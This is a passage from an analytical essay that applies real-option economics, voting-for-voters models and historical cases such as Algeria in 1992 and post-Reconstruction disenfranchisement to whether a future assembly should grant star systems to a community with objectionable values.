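Suppose the assembly can give the community any number of systems from zero to ten, including fractions of a system. It still thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the community should have all ten and a 90 percent chance that it should have none. The loss in each of the two periods is the square of the difference between the share of the ten systems the community has and the share it ought to have. An error of four systems is therefore four times as bad as an error of two.

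If nobody will learn anything, the best share is one system. If a later assembly will learn the truth, the best first share depends on what that assembly can do:

- about 0.5 systems if it can add to the share but never reduce it
- about 1.8 systems if it can reduce the share but never add to it

In a yes-or-no vote with the same losses, the assembly would refuse the community in all three cases, whether or not it expected to learn more. When the share is divisible, expecting to learn nearly doubles or nearly halves it. These changes are moderate, and the assembly never gives all ten systems to a community it is 90 percent sure should have none. It might do so in an all-or-nothing vote if recall were easy and the harm before recall small.

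The irreversibility effect holds here because the losses are additive and have a single peak. A more general check uses the value of the news after each possible first choice. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) shows that if this value steadily rises or falls with the size of the first commitment, we can tell which way expected learning moves the best choice. Where the assembly can only add to the share, the news is worth 9 if it starts by giving nothing, 8.1 if it starts with one system, and 0 if it starts with ten. This value falls as the initial share grows, so expecting to learn is a reason to start smaller.

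Several features of a real share could break this pattern. For example, a community of several million people may need a minimum amount of space to found a lasting society, so a very small share might bring most of the trouble of admission and few of its benefits. The objective could then have one peak at no share and another at a large share. If those are the only two choices worth considering, the decision is again all-or-nothing and the 1974 result applies. If a compromise between them is also attractive, the assembly could be in the same position as the town with its flood basin.

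Harm may also accumulate, as it does in the climate model. Suppose each grant is permanent, and the danger from the community depends on the total it has received and grows faster than that total. Expecting to learn could then favour a *larger* first grant, because a later assembly could respond to bad news by withholding grants it would otherwise have made. This argument is weaker for a community that most of the assembly abhors, because the assembly would have few later grants to withhold.

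An assembly that cares about the total value of the future has less reason to expect the failure found in the savings problem than one that insists every era should go well. The calculations for the divisible share also assume that a later assembly can correct one kind of error freely and the other not at all, although both may be partly correctable.

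## What if both admission and exclusion can be partly undone?

Most decisions can be partly undone, whether the choice was to act or not. A company that regrets building a factory can sell it at a loss, and a company that regrets not building one can build it later, perhaps at a higher price. Economists call each of these possibilities a *real option*, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to take or undo a practical step later at some cost. An assembly that admits the community may gain the option to recall the share, while one that excludes it may keep the option to admit it later. The assembly has to value both options to choose between admission and exclusion.

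### The widget factory

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) describes a firm that can build a factory for $800 and then make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The firm discounts future income at 10 percent a year. If it builds the factory, it can never get the $800 back.

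If the firm builds now, its expected income is worth $1,100 today, so the net present value is $300 and by the usual test it should go ahead. But it could wait a year and build only if the price rises. It would lose a year's sales, but it would avoid owning an $800 factory with income worth only $550. This plan is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. But Pindyck calculates that if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sales would then matter more than the risk of a mistake.

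The opportunity to build a factory resembles a call option, the right to buy something at a set price. The firm uses up this option when it builds. If someone had promised to buy the factory back, building would also give the firm a put option, the right to sell at a set price.

### Is this the same as quasi-option value?

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the factory example famous in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They define option value as the value of the best plan for a firm that can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan for a firm that must invest now or never. In the example, this is $386 − $300 = $86.

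Fisher argued that this is equivalent to the quasi-option value that he and Arrow had introduced. He wrote both models in the same notation, subtracted the value of the best plan without learning from the value of the best plan with it, and got the formula for quasi-option value. If the two are equivalent, environmental economists could use results from the much larger literature on investment.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, replied that Fisher's proof is flawed. The earlier land example shows the problem. Quasi-option value is 20, the value of waiting with news (80) minus the value of waiting without it (60). Dixit and Pindyck's value is 15, the value of waiting with news minus the better of developing now (65) and never developing. Fisher's subtraction gives 20 only if the planner would wait even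 without news, but without news this planner would develop at once, because 65 is more than 60.

Mensink and Requate split Dixit and Pindyck's value into quasi-option value and the value of postponement by itself, without any news. In the land example, quasi-option value is 20 and postponement loses 5, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is 15. Postponement can also be a benefit. If developing at once subtracted 5 instead of adding 5, developing now would be worth 55, and a planner with no news would gain 5 by developing later. Dixit and Pindyck's value would then be 25, which is more than the quasi-option value of 20. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases.

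A firm can use either measure to decide whether to build. Traeger shows that it should wait whenever Dixit and Pindyck's value is positive. The difference between the measures matters more for the assembly. Dixit and Pindyck's value measures the benefit of being able to put off one particular act. Quasi-option value is conditional on a first choice, so the assembly can calculate one figure for admission and another for exclusion.

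### The bad news principle

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, found a simple rule for when to stop waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, shows that a firm should make an irreversible investment now if and only if

cost of delay > probability that investing now proves a mistake × expected size of that mistake

For the widget factory, delay costs about $27, because the firm gives up $100 in sales but saves $73 by paying for the factory a year later. If the price falls, a factory that would cost $727 in today's money brings in only $500 from next year on, so building it was a $227 mistake. The price has a one-half chance of falling, so the expected mistake is $114. That is $86 more than the cost of delay, so the firm should wait.

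The size of the good outcome doesn't affect this comparison. If the high price were $250 instead of $150, building now and waiting would each be worth $500 more, and waiting would still be better by $86. But if the low price were $20 instead of $50, the advantage of waiting would grow to $236. Economists call this the "bad news principle". A firm that waits will build anyway after good news, so only the possible bad news gives it a reason to wait.

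The principle assumes that the firm can build later but can't sell. An assembly that can grant shares later but never recall them is in a similar position. Whether it should wait then depends heavily on how terrible the community might turn out to be, and little on how wonderful it might be, apart from what the community would lose in the meantime.

### The option to expand and the option to reverse

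Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, allow for both kinds of later correction. In their model, a firm buys equipment now and then learns how profitable it is. It can then buy more, perhaps at a higher price than before, or sell some, perhaps at a lower one. The value of buying one more unit now is

expected returns if the firm never buys or sells again + value of the option to sell the unit later − value of the option to buy the unit later

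The firm has a reason to invest now because it can get the option to sell only by buying the unit. But buying now also gives up the option to buy later, which is a reason to wait.

Either change can remove the widget firm's reason to wait. If the firm could sell the factory for $740 immediately after the price fell, building now would be worth as much as waiting. The same would be true if the firm could never sell the factory but the cost of building rose to $990 next year.

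Abel and colleagues conclude that a firm's reason to wait comes from being able to invest later. Irreversibility, which economists had stressed, doesn't create a reason to wait on its own. If the firm can neither sell nor buy later, the ordinary net present value test is correct.

In the assembly, recalling a share corresponds to selling, and late admission corresponds to buying later. If a member proves that a share can never be recalled, the proof removes one reason to admit the community, but it creates a reason to wait only if late admission is possible. If admission and exclusion are both final, the assembly should vote for whichever has the better expected result.

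Knowing little about the community is not, by itself, a reason to favour either vote, though members might cite it as a reason to avoid an irreversible step. Abel and colleagues show that greater uncertainty generally makes both options more valuable, so its overall effect on investment is ambiguous.

Both options may also lose value over time. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) studies firms whose expansion costs rise as competitors use up land or minerals, and whose equipment resells for less each year as it becomes obsolete. The faster expansion costs rise, the less a firm gains by waiting. In the extreme case, it should invest now whenever the ordinary test is favourable. An assembly would have a similar reason to decide early if other owners were quickly filling the remaining star systems.

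### Why the first decision tends to last

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considers a firm that can enter and leave a market many times, paying a cost each time, while the price of its product moves at random. The firm's best policy has two trigger prices. It should enter only when the price is high enough to more than cover its running costs and the interest on the cost of entry. It should leave only when the price falls well below its running costs. Between the two triggers, the firm should stay as it is, whether idle or active.

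The result is *hysteresis*, which means that an effect persists after its cause has gone. Pindyck's example is foreign companies that began selling in the United States when the dollar was strong and kept selling after it weakened. Dixit finds that even small entry and exit costs can cause considerable hysteresis.

The same can happen with shares of the future. Suppose a share adds 10 units of value if the community is acceptable and removes 40 if it isn't. If changing course lost nothing, the community should hold the share whenever the chance that it is acceptable exceeds 80 percent. If recall and late admission each lose 5 units, late admission is worthwhile only above 90 percent and recall only below 70 percent. Between 70 and 90 percent, the community should keep a share it already has but should not be given one if it was excluded. Expecting to learn more would widen this range, because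 a later assembly would also have a reason to wait for new information before changing course.

Two civilizations with the same beliefs could therefore treat the same community in opposite ways for a very long time, only because their first assemblies voted differently. This could happen even if nobody in either civilization is stubborn or irrational.

### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

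In the climate dispute described earlier, lasting damage and wasted spending on pollution control are opposing risks. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses how they jointly affect a society that expects to learn more.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) gives an example in which a government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of a pollutant, either now or in ten years. By then it will know whether each ton does 50 percent more or 50 percent less damage than it now expects, and it will act only if the damage is high. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs, because the government pays later or not at all. If 2 percent of the pollutant disappears from the environment each year, waiting adds $1.243 billion in expected damage, so the government should wait. If only 1 percent disappears, waiting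 adds $1.492 billion, so the government should act now.

Pindyck also finds a "good news principle". Suppose the possible levels of damage are further apart, at zero and twice the expected level. The government should then wait even if only 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year, because it will adopt the policy anyway if the damage proves high, but will have wasted $2 billion if it acts early and the damage proves to be zero. This is the same logic as Bernanke's, since learning that the damage is zero is good news for society but bad news for anyone who has already paid for the policy.

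The economist Sims notes that the sunk costs and political inflexibility of a policy often have a larger effect than the irreversibility of environmental damage. That comparison depends on what power stations cost and how long gases stay in the air, so the assembly can't use it to judge which of its own errors would be harder to correct.

The general principle still applies. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake that may never recover if a government fails to control pollution, so the irreversible choice is inaction. They calculate how much later information would be worth after each choice, and the prospect of learning favours the choice after which it is worth more. The 1974 result covers the case in which one choice is final and information is worth nothing after it. If neither choice is final, the answer depends on the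 details. For example, if the lake could still be saved for one more period after the government failed to act, some of the information would arrive in time to be useful, and the prospect of learning might favour either choice.

Fisher and Hanemann count the decision to build a polluting steel mill as irreversible if no news that anyone expects could make it worthwhile to convert the mill into a bowling alley, even though the conversion is physically possible. Similarly, exclusion is final if no later assembly would find late admission worthwhile, even if nothing physically prevents it.

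### A model of the two votes

A simple model, invented as an illustration and not taken from the literature, applies this principle to the assembly. Suppose a second community asks for a share, and the assembly is much less sure about this community's values than about the first's. Let p be the probability that the second community's value system is acceptable, meaning that a better-informed civilization would want to admit it. Admitting the community has value a if its value system is acceptable and −b if it isn't. Never admitting it has value 0. After the vote, the assembly learns whether the value system is acceptable, whichever way it voted.

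Let r be the chance that a later assembly recalls a wrongful admission once it recognises the error. Let s be the chance that it puts right a wrongful exclusion through late admission. The two votes are then worth:

- admission: pa − (1 − p)(1 − r)b
- exclusion: psa

An acceptable community that the assembly admits keeps its share and produces a. An unacceptable one costs b, but only if recall fails. After exclusion, the assembly gains a only if the community is acceptable and late admission succeeds. Admission is therefore the better vote when

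p(1 − s)a > (1 − p)(1 − r)b

The left side is the expected loss from a wrongful exclusion that no later assembly repairs, and the right side is the expected loss from a wrongful admission that likewise goes unrepaired.

Suppose p is 0.5, a is 10 and b is 40. If recall is likely (r = 0.9) and late admission unlikely (s = 0.1), admission is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and exclusion is worth 0.5. The assembly should admit the community, even though a lasting wrongful admission is four times as bad as a lasting wrongful exclusion.

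An assembly that expected to learn nothing would instead vote to exclude. A lasting share has an expected value of 5 − 20 = −15, so a later assembly would leave an exclusion in place, and exclusion would be worth 0. After admission, a later assembly would try to take the share back without knowing whether the community deserved it. If its chance of success is again 0.9, a tenth of the expected loss remains, and admission is worth −1.5.

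The table also shows the results when r and s change places:

| Chances of correction | Vote | Value without learning | Value with learning | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9, s = 0.1 | admit | −1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| r = 0.9, s = 0.1 | exclude | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r = 0.1, s = 0.9 | admit | −13.5 | −13 | 0.5 |
| r = 0.1, s = 0.9 | exclude | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the lower two rows, exclusion scores higher than admission, 4.5 to −13. The community, its values and the assembly's beliefs about it are the same as before.

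Both votes have a positive quasi-option value in every row, so someone who shows only that one vote preserves valuable options has not shown that it is better. In this model the two values follow a simple pattern:

- quasi-option value of admission = r × the smaller of pa and (1 − p)b
- quasi-option value of exclusion = s × the smaller of pa and (1 − p)b

The smaller of pa and (1 − p)b, here 5, is the expected loss from making a final decision without news. Both formulas contain it, so the prospect of learning favours admission whenever r is greater than s, and exclusion whenever s is greater than r, whatever the size of the stakes.

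### Reversibility and stakes

The stakes can still outweigh this effect. If b were 200 instead of 40, with r at 0.9 and s at 0.1, both quasi-option values would stay the same and learning would still favour admission. But admission would be worth −5 and exclusion 0.5, so the assembly should exclude the community. With these values of r and s, exclusion becomes the better choice once b passes 90.

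The assembly's confidence matters in the same way. It thinks the first community has only a 10 percent chance of being acceptable. With the same chances of correction and the original stakes, admission is worth −2.6 and exclusion is worth 0.1. Admission is the better vote only if p is above about 31 percent.

If r and s are equal, they cancel out of the comparison, and the assembly should vote as it would if both votes were final. With the base numbers, it should exclude the second community whether both chances are 0.1 or both are 0.9. If r and s differ, the better vote depends on the ratio between the two chances that correction fails. Raising the chance of successful recall from 98 to 99 percent halves the expected loss from wrongful admission, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent reduces that loss by only 2 percent.

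Both news principles are also special cases of the inequality. If late admission is certain, the left side is zero, and only the bad outcome b counts. If recall is certain, the right side is zero, and only the good outcome a counts. If neither is certain, both outcomes count.

Here the model differs from that of Abel and colleagues, who find that a firm with both options can ignore how extreme the best and worst news might be. They call this the "Goldilocks principle", because only news between the extremes affects the decision. Their firm can always sell at a known price, which limits its loss however bad the news. If the assembly could always recall a share at a loss of 4, a wrongful admission could never lose it more than 4. But recall has only a 90 percent chance of working, and if it fails, the civilization bears the whole of b, so the loss has no such limit.

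The assembly also has to estimate r for the cases where it would want recall. Abel and colleagues describe a steel company that wants to sell a plant because demand for steel has collapsed, but no other steel company will pay much for it. Similarly, the communities the assembly would most want to remove may be those most able to resist. If so, an estimate of r based on peaceful communities would be too high.

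Finally, the model omits the harm that an unacceptable community does before recall. If that harm is h, the value of admission falls by (1 − p)rh. With the base numbers and r at 0.9, admission loses its advantage once h exceeds about 5.6, or roughly a seventh of the loss from a permanent wrongful admission. Exclusion causes a corresponding loss by making an acceptable community wait. Adding either of these to the model assumes that gains and losses at different times can offset each other, which is doubtful if later wellbeing can't make up for suffering already inflicted.

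## How hard is it to take back a share once given?

In the earlier model, r, the chance that a later assembly revokes a wrongful admission once it recognises the error, was fixed. In practice, admission can lower r, because a share may bring its holders votes, weapons, remote settlements and descendants.

Several small obstacles to recall can together change which vote is better. For the second community in that model, if late admission would succeed only one time in ten, admission is the better vote only when r is above about 78 percent. If recall has to overcome three separate obstacles, with a 90 percent chance of getting past each, r is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, and the assembly should refuse.

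### Newcomers who vote

If the community gets seats in the assembly along with its star systems, it will vote on any proposal to take the systems back. Suppose the assembly has 100 members and recall needs a two-thirds majority. Before the community joins, 67 votes are enough. If it receives ten seats, recall needs 74 votes out of 110, and all of them must come from the original members. If the community then helps admit allies until newcomers hold 50 seats, recall needs 100 votes out of 150, and one dissenter among the original members can block it.

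Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (1998), in *Voting for Voters*, studied how newcomers change a society by voting on who joins next. Their society holds a fixed number of elections. A single vote admits a candidate, who can then vote from the next election onwards. Each member regards everyone else as a friend or an enemy, gains one unit for each period spent with a friend, and loses slightly more than one for each period spent with an enemy.

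Founders in this model sometimes keep out people they like. A candidate admitted at the last election never gets to vote, so a founder who likes the candidate but not the candidate's friends may wait until then to admit them. If friends of friends are always friends, the founders can admit all their friends at once.

A founder may even admit an enemy. In one example with four elections, a lone founder has five friends, each of whom wants to bring in a companion the founder dislikes. The companions want to bring in an outsider, who would bring in a troublemaker everyone else dislikes. The companions fear the troublemaker, so they keep the outsider out until the last election. The five friends can therefore safely invite their companions early, and the founder's total is about 4. If the founder admits the troublemaker at the start, the companions no longer have a reason to keep the outsider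 out. The five friends dislike the outsider, so they wait until the last election to admit their companions, and the founder's total rises to about 11.

An assembly therefore has to ask whom a community would let in, as well as how the community would behave. The model can't show how hard expulsion is, because Barberà and colleagues assume that nobody ever leaves.

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study groups whose present members decide who will hold power next, knowing that the next members will do the same. These groups can shrink as well as grow. In one example, an elite holds absolute power, but both it and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy, which gives the middle class some power. The elite keeps absolute rule because the middle class would use that power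 to bring in full democracy, which the elite likes least.

The same foresight can protect a member from expulsion. In their earlier *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), any group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else. Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three stay. If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the original three have enough power to expel the newcomer, with 12 between them. They can do so safely because none of them will then try to remove another.

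By this reasoning, a share is easiest to take back when the remaining members can trust one another afterwards. If each fears that its own share will be next, a large majority may agree that a member was wrongly admitted and still let it keep its share.

### A promise that works because it is hard to withdraw

Those in power sometimes give others a share because it would be hard to take back. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites in countries such as Britain gave poorer men the vote mainly to prevent revolution. They could have offered money instead, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the unrest had passed.

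In their model, the poor can threaten revolution in some years but not in others. Suppose that a poor family has 10 a year under elite rule and 16 with the most redistribution the economy can bear, and that a revolution would bring it the equivalent of 14 a year. The family values a sum received next year at 90 percent of the same sum received now. If the elite pays only in years of unrest, it can prevent a revolution only if unrest occurs in at least 63 percent of years. If unrest is rarer, the elite has to give the poor the vote, which lets them set taxes in quiet years too.

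In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a well-organised poor population is, surprisingly, less likely to gain the vote, because it threatens revolution so often that it can rely on payments without it. They suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state instead.

Giving the poor the vote can prevent a revolt only if the vote lasts. With the same numbers, if the elite had more than about a 6 percent chance each year of withdrawing the vote for good, the poor would do better to revolt while they could. The same is true when an assembly admits a community to avoid a war. A community strong enough to fight would not be satisfied with a share that the assembly could easily recall, so admissions that prevent war will tend to have a low r.

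The model assumes that nobody can rescind voting rights. Acemoglu and Robinson grant that coups happen, but they argue that excluding a group becomes relatively difficult once it can vote and has formed parties. Their *Theory of Political Transitions* notes that many military coups in Latin America aimed specifically at reducing redistribution. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* points out another weakness, found by historians of taxation, which is that states lacked the capacity to redistribute through taxes before they extended the vote. This casts doubt on what the elites were promising, but not on the claim that a promise is worth more when it is harder to break.

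To get a share back, the assembly might offer the community something the community values more than its ten systems. But once the community has handed them over, it can't make the assembly keep its promise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, says that inefficient institutions often persist because of a commitment problem. The community could reasonably refuse a generous offer for the same reason the poor refused temporary payments.

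### Shares that pay for their own defence

The holders of a share can use part of it to defend the rest, whereas a vote offers little protection against an army. How far this protects them depends on how the resources needed for attack compare with those needed for defence. In international relations, "defence-dominance" means that holding territory is much easier and takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so even a weak state can keep what it has.

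Suppose the community has ten star systems and spends the output of one on defence. If an attacker has to spend three times as much to win, recall takes the output of three systems. If the attacker has to spend a hundred times as much, recall takes the output of a hundred systems, a tenth of everything the civilization owns, to recover ten. A later assembly might accept that to stop an atrocity, but it would probably tolerate a lesser wrong. The community can also make recall harder by spending more on defence, and communities with the worst values may be the most willing to do so.

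In the past, such advantages did not last. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. Forethought's essay on path-dependence suggests that this pattern could end at "technological maturity", the hypothetical point when a civilization has invented every major technology. If defence has the advantage at that point, no later invention will help the attacker. Before then, a civilization that lacks the means to take back a share may have them a century later, though the community can also arm in that time.

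The community could start with temporary security and extend it. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for leaders who secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure another forty. If an assembly plans to review a share after fifty years, its chance to recall the share may have passed in the first decade.

The community could also keep its share without defeating anyone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on movements that combine absolute certainty, hatred of outsiders and a readiness to use violence, considers a future in which fanatics don't win overall but permanently hold a substantial part of the universe. They might use superintelligent AI to entrench their rule there.

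### Distance

If the community founds a colony 1,000 light years away, news of what happens there takes 1,000 years to come home. Any fleet the assembly sends in response takes at least another 1,000 years to arrive. Even if the assembly decides quickly, the colony therefore has at least 2,000 years to continue the offence and prepare for the fleet.

Catching the settlers on the way is hardly easier. If they leave at 99 percent of the speed of light and the assembly changes its mind a hundred years later, a radio message ordering them back would take 9,900 years to reach them, and they could ignore it. Pursuers travelling at 99.5 percent would take 19,800 years. In most cases the settlers would have arrived long before then.

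It is also hard to hold a community to the share it was given. According to Forethought, minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies outside it. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. A community with a single star system could therefore claim many more unless someone stopped the launches.

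A share in another galaxy can become physically impossible to take back. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, some galaxies that a spacecraft could reach if it left today will be out of reach for one that leaves later (Toby Ord, *The Edges of Our Universe*, 2021). If the community sends ships to such a galaxy and the assembly waits too long to pursue them, its ships can never arrive.

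Distance does protect the rest of the civilization, since a colony that nobody can reach may also be unable to threaten anyone. But it doesn't protect the first community's own children, and the assembly objects to that community mainly because of what it would do to them.

### Treaties with AI enforcement

Treaties between governments depend on people who may change their minds or be replaced by others who do. MacAskill, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in*, describes how AI could remove this weakness. The parties would train an AI system to understand a treaty and aim to enforce it. They would build all their military and police AIs to obey the treaty and to prevent anyone from building AIs that don't. They would store copies of the enforcing system in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the system's successors learned and changed, the parties could reload the original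 to check that the goals were still the same.

If such a treaty guaranteed the community its ten systems, r could be close to zero even if the community were unarmed and lived next door. If a later assembly voted unanimously for recall, its own forces might not carry out the order.

Both sides might still want the treaty. It would spare them an arms race or a war, and it would solve the commitment problem that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. But it would require methods for reading an AI's goals that are reliable enough for rivals to verify each other's systems, which MacAskill thinks possible at least in principle. The same machinery could enforce a right of recall, so its effect on r depends on the treaty's terms.

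### Beings who were not there at the vote

Recall would also affect people who did not exist when the assembly voted. A few million settlers might have billions of descendants who have never lived anywhere else and have done nothing wrong. A later assembly could admit its predecessors made a mistake and still think it has no right to take these people's home.

Digital minds would make this problem much larger. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that such minds could copy themselves far faster than people can have children. If the copies have moral status, they have claims to resources and protection. If they also have equal votes, whoever makes the most copies can win elections. A community of five million that doubled every year would pass five billion within ten years. It might grow this way because its members love life, or because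 each new member makes it harder to justify taking back the community's share.

The community could also choose what its new members want. MacAskill thinks the inhabitants of a dictatorship with advanced AI are more likely to support it sincerely than to hate it secretly, because their rulers would have designed them to support it. A civilization trying to take back the community's share would then find no allies inside. Taking control away from the community would also frustrate the deepest wishes of billions of beings, even if one objects to how they came to have those wishes.

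In the past, children have not fully inherited their parents' values, and harsh creeds have sometimes softened over a few generations without anyone intervening. This gradual correction may not happen in a community that can design its descendants to keep its values, or whose original members never die.

The assembly could take away the community's right to govern while letting everyone stay. That would end the practices it objects to and do less harm to the inhabitants than eviction. But the assembly would need to station some authority there for as long as the inhabitants disagreed, so it would still have to overcome the defences and the distance.

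### Tolerating the intolerant

Karl Popper gave the best-known argument against admitting those who would abuse admission. In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that unlimited tolerance destroys itself, because the intolerant will destroy a tolerant society that will not defend itself against them. In the present terms, Popper feared that those admitted would lower r to zero by removing the people who would have carried out the recall.

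He thought it most unwise to suppress an intolerant creed as long as argument and public opinion can keep it in check. But he still wanted society to claim the right to use force, because the creed's followers may refuse to argue and may answer with fists or pistols.

John Rawls set a stricter test in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). An intolerant sect cannot fairly complain when others refuse to tolerate it, but they may restrict its freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Rawls expected such danger to be uncommon, because people who benefit from a just constitution tend to grow loyal to it. He made exceptions for a sect strong enough to impose its will immediately, or one that grows too fast for this loyalty to develop.

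Popper and Rawls therefore differ less about principle than about how resilient free institutions are. Rawls's optimism depends on conditions that a share of the future might not meet. His sect lives among other citizens, under the same laws, and its children can leave. A community with its own star systems may share no institutions with anyone, and one that copies digital minds could grow far faster than any sect Rawls had in mind. But both men were writing about restrictions on liberty, such as banning a party or jailing its members, whereas communities excluded from a share may still live, speak and vote. Refusing them ten star systems needs a justification, though probably a weaker one than Rawls demands for taking away freedoms people already have.

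### Could communist rule be undone?

In May 1958, the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated in the magazine *The New Leader* whether the West should accept communist rule over the whole world if the only alternative were nuclear war. As the writer Thomas Moynihan recounts, Russell argued that despotism, like past dark ages, is reversible, while extinction is not. Hook replied that he had difficulty with the idea of an obligation to people not yet born.

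Hook (1962) later explained why he thought resistance could not undo such a government. The movements that fought Hitler had relied on countries that were still free or hostile to him, and after a worldwide communist victory no such countries would remain. A communist dictatorship also organises its own underground to destroy the real one. A government with the only nuclear weapons could threaten to annihilate any region that sheltered resisters, and the people there would beg the resisters to give themselves up.

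Hook also denied that the West faced Russell's choice. In *The Cold War and the West* (1962), he predicted that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He added that surrender would not guarantee survival, because China's communists might turn on the Kremlin once they had nuclear weapons. This second point weakens his case against resistance, since such a quarrel could give resisters an ally.

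Communist governments fell across eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, 74 years after the revolution that led to it. Rule that had seemed permanent to many people ended within a lifetime, mostly without war. But this does not settle the dispute, because Hook's conditions never came about. The Soviet Union had richer rivals with nuclear weapons. Its leaders grew old and died, and a successor, Mikhail Gorbachev, chose not to send troops to save the governments of eastern Europe. In China, which also had rivals, the Communist Party is still in power.

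The assembly's case resembles the real Cold War in one respect, since other communities would hold 990 of the thousand systems. It may differ in the other, because a community's rulers might never be replaced. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, so that no Gorbachev would ever succeed him. The Soviet collapse is therefore weak evidence about r for a community whose rulers do not die and whose children do not disagree with them.

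### Algeria, January 1992

Algeria held the first round of its first multiparty parliamentary election on December 26, 1991. The Islamic Salvation Front, a party that wanted an Islamic state, won 188 of the 430 seats and needed only 28 more for a majority. On January 11, 1992, five days before the second round, the army forced the president to resign. The authorities then cancelled the second round and, in March, banned the party. Supporters of the cancellation made the argument that Edward Djerejian, an American diplomat, later summed up as "one person, one vote, one time": an Islamist government would never allow another free election.

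The war that followed lasted about a decade. Estimates of the number of people killed generally range from 100,000 to 200,000.

The generals acted as if r were close to zero, and nobody knows whether they were right. Ali Belhadj, one of the party's two main leaders, had openly rejected democracy, while the other, Abbassi Madani, was more conciliatory. The party had controlled more than half of the country's municipalities since winning local elections in 1990, but running town councils under a hostile national government is little evidence of how it would treat the constitution if it controlled parliament.

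The generals may have underestimated r. An army that could remove a president and cancel an election in January might well have been able to remove an Islamist government a year or two later. Egypt's army did so in July 2013, after Mohamed Morsi had been president for a year, and Egyptian security forces killed more than 800 of his supporters in a single day that August. The Algerian generals may have feared that a government in office would first replace them with its own officers. If they were right, their power to remove it would not have lasted.

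The death toll shows that excluding a group can be far from safe when the group is large and expected to win. It doesn't show that admission would have been better, since a war might have followed that too. The assembly's first community is small and would lose nothing it already has, so it has less reason and less ability to fight. A closer parallel would be a community that had won its share under agreed rules and then had the assembly cancel the award.

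### The vote in the American South

After the American Civil War, Congress required the defeated southern states to let Black men vote, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited states from denying the vote because of race. In Mississippi, about two thirds of Black men of voting age were registered in 1867. By 1892, two years after the state adopted a new constitution, fewer than 9,000 of about 147,000 were registered, or roughly 6 percent. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896, 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904.

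White southerners took the vote back from most Black men, first through violence and fraud, and later through poll taxes and literacy tests, with clauses that exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote. The Fifteenth Amendment stayed in force throughout. In Mississippi, nonwhite registration was below 7 percent shortly before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and reached about 60 percent within a few years.

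The disenfranchisement of Black southerners after Reconstruction shows that a society can reverse an admission, even one that its constitution guarantees. It contradicts the assumption that nobody can rescind voting rights. Black southerners had the vote but little land and no army, so their rights lasted only while others were willing to enforce them. Their opponents had property and armed organisations, and after 1877 federal troops no longer restrained them.

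A share of the future is lasting control over resources, which freed people mostly lacked when southern states easily took back their vote. Holders of ten star systems could use those resources to defend their share, so the southern case is a poor guide to how easily an assembly could take it back. It is a better guide when a share exists only on paper or its holders depend on others for protection.

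The southern case also exposes a gap in the earlier model, where r applies only to admissions that deserve reversal. The disenfranchisement of Black southerners was itself the wrong. A civilization that can easily expel a community may expel one that should have stayed. Let w be the chance that a later assembly wrongly takes back the share of an acceptable community, and suppose that it never returns it. Admission is then worth

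p(1 − w)a − (1 − p)(1 − r)b

With the second community's numbers, and with r at 0.9 and s at 0.1, admission is no longer better than exclusion once w exceeds one half. Black citizens of Mississippi and Louisiana lost their rightful admission to the electorate for about seventy years, and they regained it only because the federal government had power over the states that had taken it away. A civilization spread across many star systems may have no government with that kind of power.

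## How hard is it to reverse an exclusion?

An assembly that denies a community ten star systems may keep those systems empty, give them to other claimants, or see the community disappear. People call all three exclusion, but a later assembly could reverse the first fairly easily and could hardly reverse the last. The chance of late admission, s, therefore depends on what happens after the refusal.

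### Withholding, reallocation and eradication

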